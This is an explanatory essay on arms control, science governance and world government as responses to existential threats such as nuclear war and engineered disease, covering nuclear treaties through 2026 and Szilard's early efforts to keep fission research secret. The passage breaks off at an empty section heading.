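# Arms Control, Science Governance and World Government as Responses to Existential Threats

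## What the threats are and what has been proposed against them

An existential threat is a danger that could kill everyone or permanently destroy humanity's prospects. Nuclear war is the oldest human-made threat of this kind, and many people now count engineered diseases and advanced artificial intelligence as existential threats too. Since 1945, people who feared that technology could end civilisation have proposed three main remedies: treaties that limit weapons, governance of the research that leads to weapons, and a world government able to enforce its rules on every state. A hybrid proposal would put a single dangerous technology under a world authority and leave other political matters to the states.

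"Catastrophic" is a wider term than "existential" because it also covers disasters on the scale of a civilisation from which people would recover. In *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955), the philosopher Bertrand Russell, the physicist Albert Einstein and nine other scientists made the same distinction without using either term. They wrote that if everyone in London, New York and Moscow died, the world might recover within a few centuries, but that a war with many hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race because radioactive dust could drift far beyond the targets. They added that no expert called this outcome certain or could rule it out.

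The idea that humanity could come to an end is fairly new. People have told stories about the end of the world since the Mesopotamian flood myth, but in most of them humanity carries on, either on Earth or in an afterlife. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) traces the modern idea partly to the discovery of fossils, which showed that whole species had died out, and finds it first fully expressed in fiction such as Mary Shelley's *The Last Man* (1826). Sustained scientific concern began with the atomic bomb.

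### The main terms

Arms control means agreements between states that limit the number, type, testing or use of weapons while the states keep their sovereignty. The political theorist Hedley Bull defined it in 1961 as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). *The Foundations of Arms Control*, by Daase and Kuhn, lists its usual purposes as making war less likely, limiting the destruction if war comes, and lowering the cost of preparing for it. None of these requires fewer weapons. For example, a hotline between two capitals leaves both arsenals unchanged, and an agreement may even let the weaker side build up to restore a balance.

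Disarmament is the elimination of a class of weapons, so a treaty that caps two countries at a thousand warheads each is arms control rather than disarmament. People often confuse the two, partly because diplomats also use "disarmament" for any reduction along the way to elimination. Advocates of disarmament have tended to see weapons and arms races in themselves as a cause of war, while advocates of arms control worry more about particular situations, above all those in which each side gains by striking first. The international-relations scholar Hans Morgenthau contrasted disarmament with arms control, which he described as "a mere regulation of the arms race".

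Any such agreement needs verification, a way for the parties to find out whether the others are complying, and enforcement, a way to penalise or use force against anyone who breaks a rule or refuses to join. Both are harder with dual-use technology, which has peaceful as well as military or destructive uses. A country with a large peaceful programme may be capable of breakout, which means moving from permitted activity to a usable weapon before others can respond.

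Science governance consists of the rules, institutions and professional norms that steer research and technology, whether or not a weapon exists yet. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, Sundaram (2023) argues for defining governance broadly, as how people shape and steer a technology and not only how governments regulate it. Under that definition, scientists' training and laboratory habits matter alongside legislation.

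As the atomic scientists used the term, international control means that a world body owns or manages the dangerous technology itself, rather than only inspecting programmes that national governments run. The best-known design is the Atomic Development Authority, proposed in the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946).

All these arrangements operate under international anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can compel them. Anarchy in this sense can still be orderly, since states trade, sign treaties and mostly keep them. But a state under attack has no world police to call. Specialists call this the "9-1-1 problem", according to Daase and Kuhn.

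A world government would end that condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines it as all humankind united under one common political authority. To stop an existential threat, that authority would also need enough force to impose its decisions. It could be centralised or a federation that leaves most matters to its members.

Global governance is a looser arrangement than world government, though both involve powerful international institutions. *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) sets out the dispute between their supporters. The globalisation scholar Anthony McGrew would give more formal power to existing bodies, such as the World Trade Organization and the UN Security Council. The theorist Alexander Wendt replies that this would not address "unauthorized violence by rogue Great Powers". The European Union illustrates his point. Its members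 have pooled a good deal of authority but kept control of defence, and the Union could not stop Britain from joining the Iraq war. An arrangement is therefore global governance if a powerful member can go to war against the wishes of the central body, however many rules that body issues.

### Why separate states struggle with such threats

Thomas Hobbes thought that individuals need a sovereign to keep them from misery, but he did not think that states need one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that anarchy among states is easier to bear than anarchy among individuals, because rival states still protect the work and livelihood of their own subjects. Existential threats weaken this argument because the harm falls on everyone, including people whose government had no part in causing it, and no state can protect its subjects from it by governing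 well at home.

A country that gives up a weapon or a risky line of research bears the whole burden itself but shares the added safety with the rest of the world. Each government therefore does best if the others hold back and it does not. Political scientists call this a collective action problem, and they call a government that leaves the effort to others a free rider.

Fear can produce the same result even when no state wants to exploit another. In the security dilemma, which Daase and Kuhn describe, one state arms to protect itself, a neighbour sees this as a threat and arms in turn, and both end up less safe. Good inspections can reassure a frightened state that would disarm if its rival did, but they do little about a state that prefers to leave the burden to others. The usual answer to that problem is enforcement.

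Governments normally learn from failure. When a bridge collapses, engineers rewrite the code. An existential disaster would leave nobody to do this or, as Sundaram points out, to collect the insurance. Even a small risk becomes large if it persists. If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, the chance of getting through a century without one is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. Beard and Bronson cite a 2013 estimate that the odds of a nuclear war between 1945 and 2011 were 61 per cent, or roughly 1.4 per cent a year if the risk was constant. They caution that nobody may ever know the true figure. Whatever it is, an arrangement that only makes disaster unlikely each year will probably fail eventually unless it keeps improving.

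### The scientists' movement, 1945 to 1955

The people who built the atomic bomb were among the first to think this through, and at first they did not choose between the remedies. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill to talk to the Soviet Union about the secret project, hoping to prevent an arms race. *Once More Into the Breach* (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021) quotes Churchill as responding that Bohr "ought to be confined".

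In June 1945 a committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory made a similar case in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They expected other countries to catch up within years whatever the United States kept secret. They thought the best protection was an international authority that made all resort to force impossible. Failing that, they wanted a specific agreement against a nuclear arms race, backed by real controls, since "no paper agreement can be sufficient". They suggested that a control board might ration uranium ore and keep its own agents at the mines. They ranked the three proposals by how much each would achieve, and asked for whatever governments would accept.

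After Hiroshima the scientists could argue in public. The Chicago group founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* within four months, and many of the same people helped set up what became the Federation of American Scientists in Washington. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the project had enriched its uranium, a group of scientists called in November 1945 for "international control with teeth in it". Four Oak Ridge scientists then wrote to 154 prominent people, most of them American or British, to ask how to bring about a world government, and more than a hundred replied, as Inkstick reports from the archives.

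Einstein became chairman of a new Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists in May 1946. According to Teaching Social Studies' *Einstein's Postwar Campaign to Save the World from Nuclear Destruction*, most of the early movement thought world government was the best answer but saw good reason to pursue more immediate aims as the Cold War took shape. The committee discussed both at its July 1947 meeting, which TIME covered in *ATOMIC AGE* (1947). The chemist Harold Urey reported that atomic scientists generally approved of the American plan for international control, but that the UN talks on it were making no progress. The committee also called for a "supranational government" and declared that nothing less was realistic. TIME observed drily that the scientists did not go much further into the politics. The committee disbanded in 1951.

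By 1953 both superpowers had the atomic bomb and had tested thermonuclear weapons. On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a BBC radio talk, "Man's Peril", and the public response led him to draft a statement for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to sign. Einstein signed it shortly before he died in April 1955, and Russell presented the statement, known as the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, to the press in London on 9 July.

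The Russell-Einstein Manifesto states that only the abolition of war would remove the danger, and that this would demand "distasteful limitations of national sovereignty". A ban on nuclear weapons alone would not hold, because both sides would start making them again as soon as war broke out, and if only one side did so, it would win. The signatories still welcomed a ban, "though only as a first step", because it would ease tension and reduce the fear of surprise attack. Two of them added reservations in footnotes. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote that any limits on sovereignty must be agreed by all and in the interests of all, and the American geneticist Hermann Muller insisted that a nuclear ban be accompanied by a balanced reduction of all armaments.

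The Manifesto had asked scientists to meet in conference, and two years later they did. The industrialist Cyrus Eaton hosted 22 participants at a retreat in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Seven were American, three Soviet and one Chinese, according to McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*. They divided into working groups on radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the social responsibilities of scientists, but had no group on world government. The meetings became a permanent series, the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, and their influence came mainly through arms control. Beard and Bronson credit them with vital background work for the test-ban treaty of 1963, the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Pugwash shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had signed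 the Manifesto.

### An example: an engineered virus

Suppose virologists discover how to make a virus that spreads as easily as influenza and kills most of the people who catch it. A government might build it as a weapon. A medical laboratory might make it for research and let it escape, or a handful of people might release it on purpose.

An arms-control treaty mainly addresses the threat from governments. The parties would promise not to develop or store the virus and might agree to admit inspectors. If they kept this promise, no army would have the virus, and a state that feared a rival's programme would have less reason to start its own. But vaccine research uses much of the same equipment and skill, so an inspector could find a laboratory and still not know what it was for. A state could also keep its scientists in practice on permitted work, then start making the virus in a crisis.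 The treaty would not cover accidents or private groups unless each government passed and enforced laws at home.

A science-governance rule could take effect before anyone had made the virus. Funders could refuse to pay for the experiment, journals could withhold the method, and laboratories could do the riskiest work only behind strict physical barriers. Molecular biologists took such steps at Asilomar in California in 1975, when they matched levels of containment to the estimated risk of experiments with recombined DNA and recommended postponing some, including work with DNA from disease-causing organisms. Science governance is the best of the remedies against an accidental escape, but it is weak against anyone who means harm. The Asilomar agenda left out biological warfare, as Sundaram notes, and a secret military programme would not try to publish its work in a journal. Researchers might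 also move to a country with looser rules.

Under a single-technology authority, a world body would run every laboratory that handled such viruses, and all other work on them would be illegal. Inspectors would not have to judge the staff's intentions, because any unlicensed laboratory would be a violation, but they would still have difficulty finding one. The Chicago scientists of 1945 could propose rationing uranium because a bomb needed a great deal of ore and very large plants, whereas a virus needs neither and copies itself. The authority's own laboratories could also leak, and a government could seize the ones on its territory. If the authority had no forces of its own, it would then depend on other states to respond. It would also have no power over the next dangerous technology.

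A world government could apply one law to every laboratory and person, and enforce it with police where a treaty body would only protest. It would also remove the usual motive for a military programme, since there would be no rival state to fight, although a faction in a civil war might still want the virus. It would not end accidents or murder. National governments have not eradicated crime, and a world government would have a larger area to police. Private groups would be the hardest to stop, because doing so might require close surveillance of a great many people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis concerns dangers of this kind. Bostrom suggests that some attainable technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless policing and global governance become far stronger. The same powers could also serve a worldwide tyranny that nothing inside or outside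 it could end. Establishing a world government might also take so long that the virus would be made well before then.

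## Arms control: limiting weapons between sovereign states

Governments have tried arms control more often than any other remedy for the nuclear danger because it requires the least of them. They keep their sovereignty, their rivalries and most of their weapons. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, is the classic statement of the case for this approach. It describes the military relation between potential enemies as "not one of pure conflict and opposition" (quoted in Moodie and Zhang, *Bolstering Arms Control in a Contested Geopolitical Environment*). Two countries may disagree about everything else and still share an interest in avoiding a war and its consequences.

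### How enemies can cooperate without trust

Schelling had worked out much of the reasoning in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960. Suppose two countries keep their missiles in the open, where a surprise attack would destroy most of them. Neither government may want a war, but each knows that the other would gain by striking first, so a false alarm during a crisis could push either of them into firing. Now suppose that both put their missiles on submarines that nobody can find. Firing first no longer prevents retaliation, so a government that sees a doubtful signal on its radar can wait. This makes both countries safer without reducing the number of missiles or improving relations between them.

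Schelling wrote that this common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He expected enemies to reach an understanding more easily if they admitted how little they trusted each other. Ancient despots had reached such understandings by exchanging hostages and drinking wine from the same glass, and he thought two nuclear forces capable of retaliation were in some ways an exchange of hostages.

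Schelling judged arms control measures by whether they made war less likely, mainly by reducing the advantage of striking first. By this standard, a weapon that can destroy a city but cannot hit a missile silo is preferable to a more accurate one, because it is useful only for retaliation. Good arms control might also cost more money than it saved, and it was an open question whether enemies should negotiate for fewer weapons, more weapons or different ones.

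He admitted this was hard to judge. A reconnaissance satellite might warn of an attack or help the attacker choose targets, and experts could change their minds about its effect before diplomats had drafted a treaty. A narrow measure would also tend to favour one side. Negotiators could offset these biases in a larger package, but then fewer people would understand what they were agreeing to.

Arms control did not always need a treaty. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without signing an agreement. Schelling counted this as arms control because each side held back only while the others did, and he suggested that it might last. About a year after he wrote this, the Soviet Union resumed testing, and in October 1961 it exploded the largest bomb ever built.

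### The main nuclear agreements

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What they destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Each side's own sensors | Nothing |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The number of countries with nuclear weapons | International inspectors in the non-nuclear states | Nothing, though South Africa dismantled six bombs before joining in 1991 |
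| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | Long-range missile launchers: up to 1,054 on land and 710 at sea for the US, 1,618 and 950 for the Soviet Union | Satellites | Some older launchers, to make room for new ones at sea |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Missile defences: 200 interceptors each, cut to 100 in 1974 | Satellites | Almost nothing |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors at bases, destruction sites and one factory on each side | 2,692 missiles: 1,846 Soviet and 846 American |
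| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads, under agreed counting rules, on 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Twelve kinds of inspection, and shared data from missile tests | More than 2,000 launchers and bombers |
| New START, 2010 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers each | Up to 18 inspections a year, and data exchanges twice a year | Some launchers and bombers; both sides also converted others |

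Verification shaped these agreements from the start. In 1963 the superpowers discussed banning all nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. Washington asked for seven and Moscow offered three. Without inspectors, neither could reliably tell a small underground test from an earthquake, so their treaty banned only tests that each could detect from outside the other's territory. Radioactive fallout declined, but both countries moved their testing underground and carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980, respectively.

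The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a bomb before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In March 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since American security guarantees also helped persuade West Germany and Japan not to build their own. Still, preventing new nuclear arsenals may be arms control's largest achievement.

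The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first limits on the superpowers' long-range missiles. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers because they could be counted in satellite photographs. The photographs could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and engineers had just learned to put several on one missile and aim each at a different target.

Putting more warheads on each missile can make it advantageous to strike first, even if the number of launchers stays the same. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 50 silos and has nothing left. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep 80 in reserve. SALT I therefore capped the number of launchers while the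 superpowers were making each one more dangerous, and the world's stock of warheads kept growing for another fourteen years.

The ABM (anti-ballistic missile) Treaty came closer to Schelling's ideal. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. A country with such a defence might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overwhelm the defence. Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union left themselves almost undefended, which made retaliation certain and removed one reason to build more missiles.

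Inspections began with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), which according to Moodie and Zhang took almost seven years to negotiate. Soviet inspectors took up permanent posts outside a missile plant in Utah, and American inspectors did the same at Votkinsk in Russia. Crews blew up, burned or crushed the missiles while officers from the other side watched. But they removed the nuclear warheads first, and each country kept its own.

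The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) extended inspection to long-range forces. The US Air Force cut up hundreds of B-52 bombers in the Arizona desert and left the pieces in the open for Russian satellites to photograph. START I assigned each type of missile a standard number of warheads, but under New START each side declared how many it had actually loaded. To check these declarations, inspectors arrived at short notice and picked a missile. The base crew removed its nose cone and covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing the design. The two countries carried out 328 inspections under New START.

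No treaty ever required the United States or the Soviet Union, later Russia, to destroy a warhead. Inspectors watching a warhead being dismantled could learn secrets of its design, and negotiators never agreed on a way to prevent this. SALT II (1979) and START II (1993) never entered into force, and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) still has not. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build missile defences, and it left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

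### How much of the fall in warheads the treaties caused

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), estimated that 12,187 remained in January 2026. That is a fall of 83 per cent. About 9,745 of the remaining warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the others were retired and awaiting dismantlement.

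The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War caused most of the reductions. Declassified US government figures put the American stockpile at 22,217 warheads in 1989 and 10,979 in September 1994. START I entered into force that December, so the United States had halved its stockpile before the treaty became binding. Much of the cut came from promises exchanged without a treaty or inspections. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most American short-range nuclear weapons from service, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. This was the informal arms control that Schelling had described, though it took the imminent collapse of the Soviet Union to bring it about.

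The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that states cannot agree on serious limits while they might fight each other, and have little need of limits once they can agree. The record only partly supports him. The superpowers signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, and SALT I during the Vietnam War. But the agreements they made in hostile times set caps or banned certain activities. Deep cuts began only in 1987, when relations were already improving.

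The treaties helped make the cuts last. A Russian general in 2005 did not have to guess how many missiles the Americans had kept, because the Americans reported the numbers and Russian officers went to check. Without that information, each side would have had reason to plan for the worst and keep more weapons in reserve. The two governments probably wanted smaller arsenals because their rivalry had ended, and the treaties made them feel safe enough to keep cutting after relations soured again.

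The founders of arms control judged success by the likelihood and violence of war, and warhead totals are a poor measure of either. SIPRI estimates that between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are still on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. A world with 12,000 warheads may or may not be much less likely to have a nuclear war than a world with 70,000, depending on how governments deploy the warheads and what they fight about.

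### The dispute with advocates of disarmament

Under Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, all members undertake "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. Most non-nuclear states regard this as part of a bargain in which they renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers agreed to work towards giving up theirs. In 1996 the International Court of Justice held unanimously that governments must bring such negotiations to a conclusion as well as start them. The nuclear powers reply that Article VI sets no deadline and that it also refers to general and complete disarmament, which would cover every country's armed forces.

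In 2017 a group of states that had lost patience wrote their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to make, test, own, host or threaten to use nuclear weapons. A UN conference adopted it with 122 votes in favour, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its supporters hope to make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical and biological ones, which other conventions already prohibit. They also make the serious argument that deterrence is risky because it has to work in every crisis, under every leader and despite every faulty warning system, for as long as the weapons exist. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the treaty's members in November that "total elimination is the only guarantee" against another use of nuclear weapons (allAfrica, 2026).

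Schelling had challenged that guarantee in "The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament" (1962). People would still know how to make bombs after governments had dismantled them all. If a war or a grave crisis broke out in a disarmed world, each side would have to assume that the other was rebuilding, and the first to finish even a few bombs could destroy its rival's factories or dictate terms. The race to rearm might recreate the pressure to strike first that arms control was meant to remove. Cheating would also matter more, because ten hidden warheads would make no difference between countries with 1,000 each but would give one of two disarmed countries a monopoly. Schelling did not rule out disarmament, but he concluded that its designers would have to make the race to rearm stable, so that a country that fell a few weeks behind would not be at its rival's mercy.

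The journalist Jonathan Schell used this argument to support abolition in *The Abolition* (1984). If nuclear powers can always rebuild, he reasoned, then a country that cheats can always expect retaliation, only later. Countries could therefore abolish their warheads and rely on their ability to make new ones as a deterrent. Schell would have let them keep the means to rearm within weeks, defences against a small surprise attack, and conventional forces suited only to defence. With nothing to launch, an accident or a false alarm could no longer kill millions within the hour. Two years earlier, in *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell had argued that getting rid of the bomb would mean giving up national sovereignty, and deterrence without weapons was a way to avoid doing so.

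In "A World Without Nuclear Weapons?" (2009), Schelling was still unconvinced. He pictured a dozen countries with plans for rapid rearmament and lists of rival facilities to attack, so that any crisis could become a nuclear one. Who is right depends on what happens in the weeks between a decision to rearm and the first finished bomb. Schell's deterrence could hold if inspectors notice at once and every country can rebuild at several protected sites, but Schelling is right if one country can get a decisive head start. No two rivals have tried such an arrangement, so there is no direct evidence either way. One clear advantage of Schell's scheme over present arsenals is that it gives people time to discover a mistake.

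Both rejected an older vision of disarmament in which only an international authority keeps weapons. In his 1960 essay, Schelling observed that few people had asked what weapons such an authority would need, whether anyone would believe its threats, or whether it too might be vulnerable to surprise attack.

### The state of arms control at the end of 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no treaty now limits the number of American or Russian nuclear weapons. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) dates the last such gap to the Reagan years, or to the early Nixon years if the ABM Treaty counts as a limit on arms. The treaty had been failing for some time. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Wilfred Wan of SIPRI explains in the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that Moscow cited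 American aims in the Ukraine war to justify the suspension. China broke off its own arms-control dialogue with Washington in 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe New START's numerical limits for another year. When the treaty expired, American and Russian envoys had reportedly agreed informally to a six-month version, but it included no inspections or agreed definitions. Lewis thought this left Russia largely free to do as it liked, and he suspected the United States would do the same. American submarines could take more warheads to sea, and the navy could probably reopen the four missile tubes it had disabled on each boat. By August, Washington had declined to pursue the Russian offer, Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (roughly, "How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good") (2026).

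The long decline in nuclear warheads has almost stopped. According to SIPRI (2026), the world total fell by only 54 between January 2025 and January 2026, and only because the United States and Russia kept dismantling retired weapons. The number in military stockpiles rose from 9,614 to 9,745. Russia accounts for most of that increase, though SIPRI also revises its estimates as new information comes in. SIPRI expects the world total to start rising in the coming years.

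China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. SIPRI estimates it at about 620 warheads, compared with 3,700 in the American military stockpile and 4,400 in the Russian. China has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields in the north and could have as many intercontinental missiles as either Russia or the United States by about 2030. Even with 1,000 warheads, it would have only about a quarter as many as either country has now.

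Arms control is harder among three states than between two. A common limit at China's level would require the United States and Russia to scrap more than 80 per cent of their stockpiles, while a common limit at their level would encourage China to build thousands more weapons. If the United States instead sought to match its rivals' combined arsenals, each of them would have a reason to build more. Under the theory developed by arms control's founders, each side needs only a force that can survive an attack, not equal numbers. But governments find equal limits much easier to justify at home.

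Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Trump said they were "uniquely positioned" to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin conclude historic summit*, 2026), but their joint declaration contained no arms-control commitments. They reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no date for it (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). They did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty, which Trump has long wanted and which China rejects because its arsenal is so much smaller. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply. Ronald Reagan had used the sentence about nuclear war since 1982, and he and Mikhail Gorbachev first adopted it jointly in Geneva in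 1985. A treaty followed within about two years, after long negotiations between their officials.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's four-week review conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the breakdown largely to one sentence in the draft, which said that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities. A plan for a conference on the Middle East had prevented agreement in 2015, and Russia's occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant had prevented it in 2022. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) concludes from this pattern that the conferences should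 not focus on regional disputes. The treaty remains in force and its members still expressed general support for it, but the non-nuclear states again got no new commitment under Article VI.

Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference from 30 November to 4 December and agreed on a declaration attacking "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts", as quoted in *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also set up a UN-managed programme to help people harmed by nuclear tests, but postponed a trust fund to pay for it. The treaty now has 75 parties, and all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the meeting, according to the Daily Sitka Sentinel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). Consensus was easier to reach because none of the participants had nuclear weapons to give up.

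Libby Flatoff of the Arms Control Association told the conference in *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026) that the ban had strengthened the norm against nuclear weapons but had not put enough pressure on the states that own them. She asked members to press for a freeze on the size of the largest arsenals, an end to new types of weapon, and talks between the United States and Russia on a successor to New START.

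## Science governance: steering research and technology before weapons exist

The Partial Test Ban Treaty came eighteen years after the first atomic bomb, when four countries already had the weapon. Supporters of science governance think this is too late to begin controlling a weapon. By the time diplomats meet, armed forces have built their plans around it, and every government fears that its rivals will secretly keep some. Even if every government gave up the weapon, people would still know how to make it, which was Schelling's objection to disarmament. Treaties also bind states, but advances in biology may soon let a small group do damage that once took a national programme. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis rests partly on that prospect.

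A weapon is easier to prevent while it is still an idea for an experiment. A biologist who wants to make a virus more contagious usually needs a grant, a suitable laboratory, a company willing to sell synthetic DNA, and a journal to publish the result. Funders, suppliers and editors are far fewer than the people who could misuse the result once it is published. But they must decide on little evidence, because a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about what it will do. Sundaram calls this the Collingridge dilemma.

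### Rules from above and the habits of scientists

One school wants governments to set binding rules. They can license laboratories and require more protection for more dangerous work, from an open bench for harmless bacteria to sealed rooms and air-supplied suits for viruses such as Ebola. They can also control materials. A company that makes DNA to order can compare each order with the genomes of known pathogens and check who the customer is before shipping. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats this screening and laboratory regulation as part of preventing a biological disaster. Governments and editors can also keep a dangerous method out of print. Binding rules have the advantage of applying to careless and ambitious researchers as well as conscientious ones.

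Sundaram thinks this school overlooks most of what shapes scientists' behaviour. Sundaram argues that scientists already govern one another through training, professional codes and the customs of each laboratory, so debates about biotechnology often pose a false choice between a state that directs research and a market that leaves it alone. For example, in interviews about do-it-yourself biology, which outsiders picture as the work of lone amateurs in garages, Sundaram learned of community laboratories that vet new members, make them work in pairs and hold them to a code of ethics. In 2020 several people who run these laboratories helped write a shared biosafety handbook.

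But these laboratories have a reputation to protect, and someone planning an attack would probably avoid them. Professional culture is also weak in some of the places where it matters most. Sundaram found little sign that pathogen researchers had thought about their wider responsibilities beyond legally required safety procedures, and concerns have usually come from outsiders. A doctoral student with doubts about a project depends on its leader for money, equipment and a career. Sundaram proposes that universities protect such students and teach existential risk in science degrees. These reforms are sensible, but they would take many years to change a field.

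### Szilard and the secret of the chain reaction

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard tried to control nuclear research before almost anyone else believed it could produce a weapon. In 1933, as a refugee in England, he realized that if one neutron could make an atom release two, each of those might do the same to another atom, and the energy would multiply in a chain reaction. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), which draws on private papers and interviews, reports that the leading British physicists thought the reaction unworkable and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money. Szilard had predicted that people would think it "premature to take some action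 until it will be too late".

News reached New York in January 1939 that uranium atoms could split. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on how many neutrons each splitting atom released. Szilard, who had moved to New York, asked Enrico Fermi at Columbia University to keep the work quiet. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and replied "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris about the danger of bombs and promised to cable if the Americans agreed on secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had given up, and in March they published their finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons.

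The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. German troops had occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia that week, and Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then worked out a fuller plan. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who discovered what first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, as did Niels Bohr, who doubted that it would work, and only the French had yet to accept.

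Joliot refused in early April. He believed in open science, and he needed to publish first to raise money for nuclear power. He also doubted that everyone would keep to a pact which, as far as he knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. And an American news service had wrongly reported that a group in Washington had already announced the French result. On 22 April his team published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. According to Weart, this convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

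The second attempt to keep fission research secret went better. In early 1940 Szilard withheld his own calculations for a nuclear reactor. Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, then measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found the number low enough for a reactor to use carbon to slow neutrons down. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but Columbia's George Pegram took Szilard's side. German physicists later got the measurement wrong, gave up on carbon, and spent the war trying to obtain enough heavy water instead. At Princeton, Louis Turner agreed to hold back a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for bombs, later named plutonium.

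In June 1940, two Berkeley physicists unknowingly published the first step towards plutonium, and the protests that followed helped bring about restrictions on publishing fission research. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee had stopped American publication of fission research, without any help from the government. France was falling at the time, and physicists who would have refused to cooperate six months earlier now thought of themselves as practically at war.

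The secrecy probably slowed Germany, but it did not prevent the bomb, which many of the same scientists went on to build. The secrecy also alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov, who noticed in 1942 that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a weapon.

### Why one laboratory can be enough

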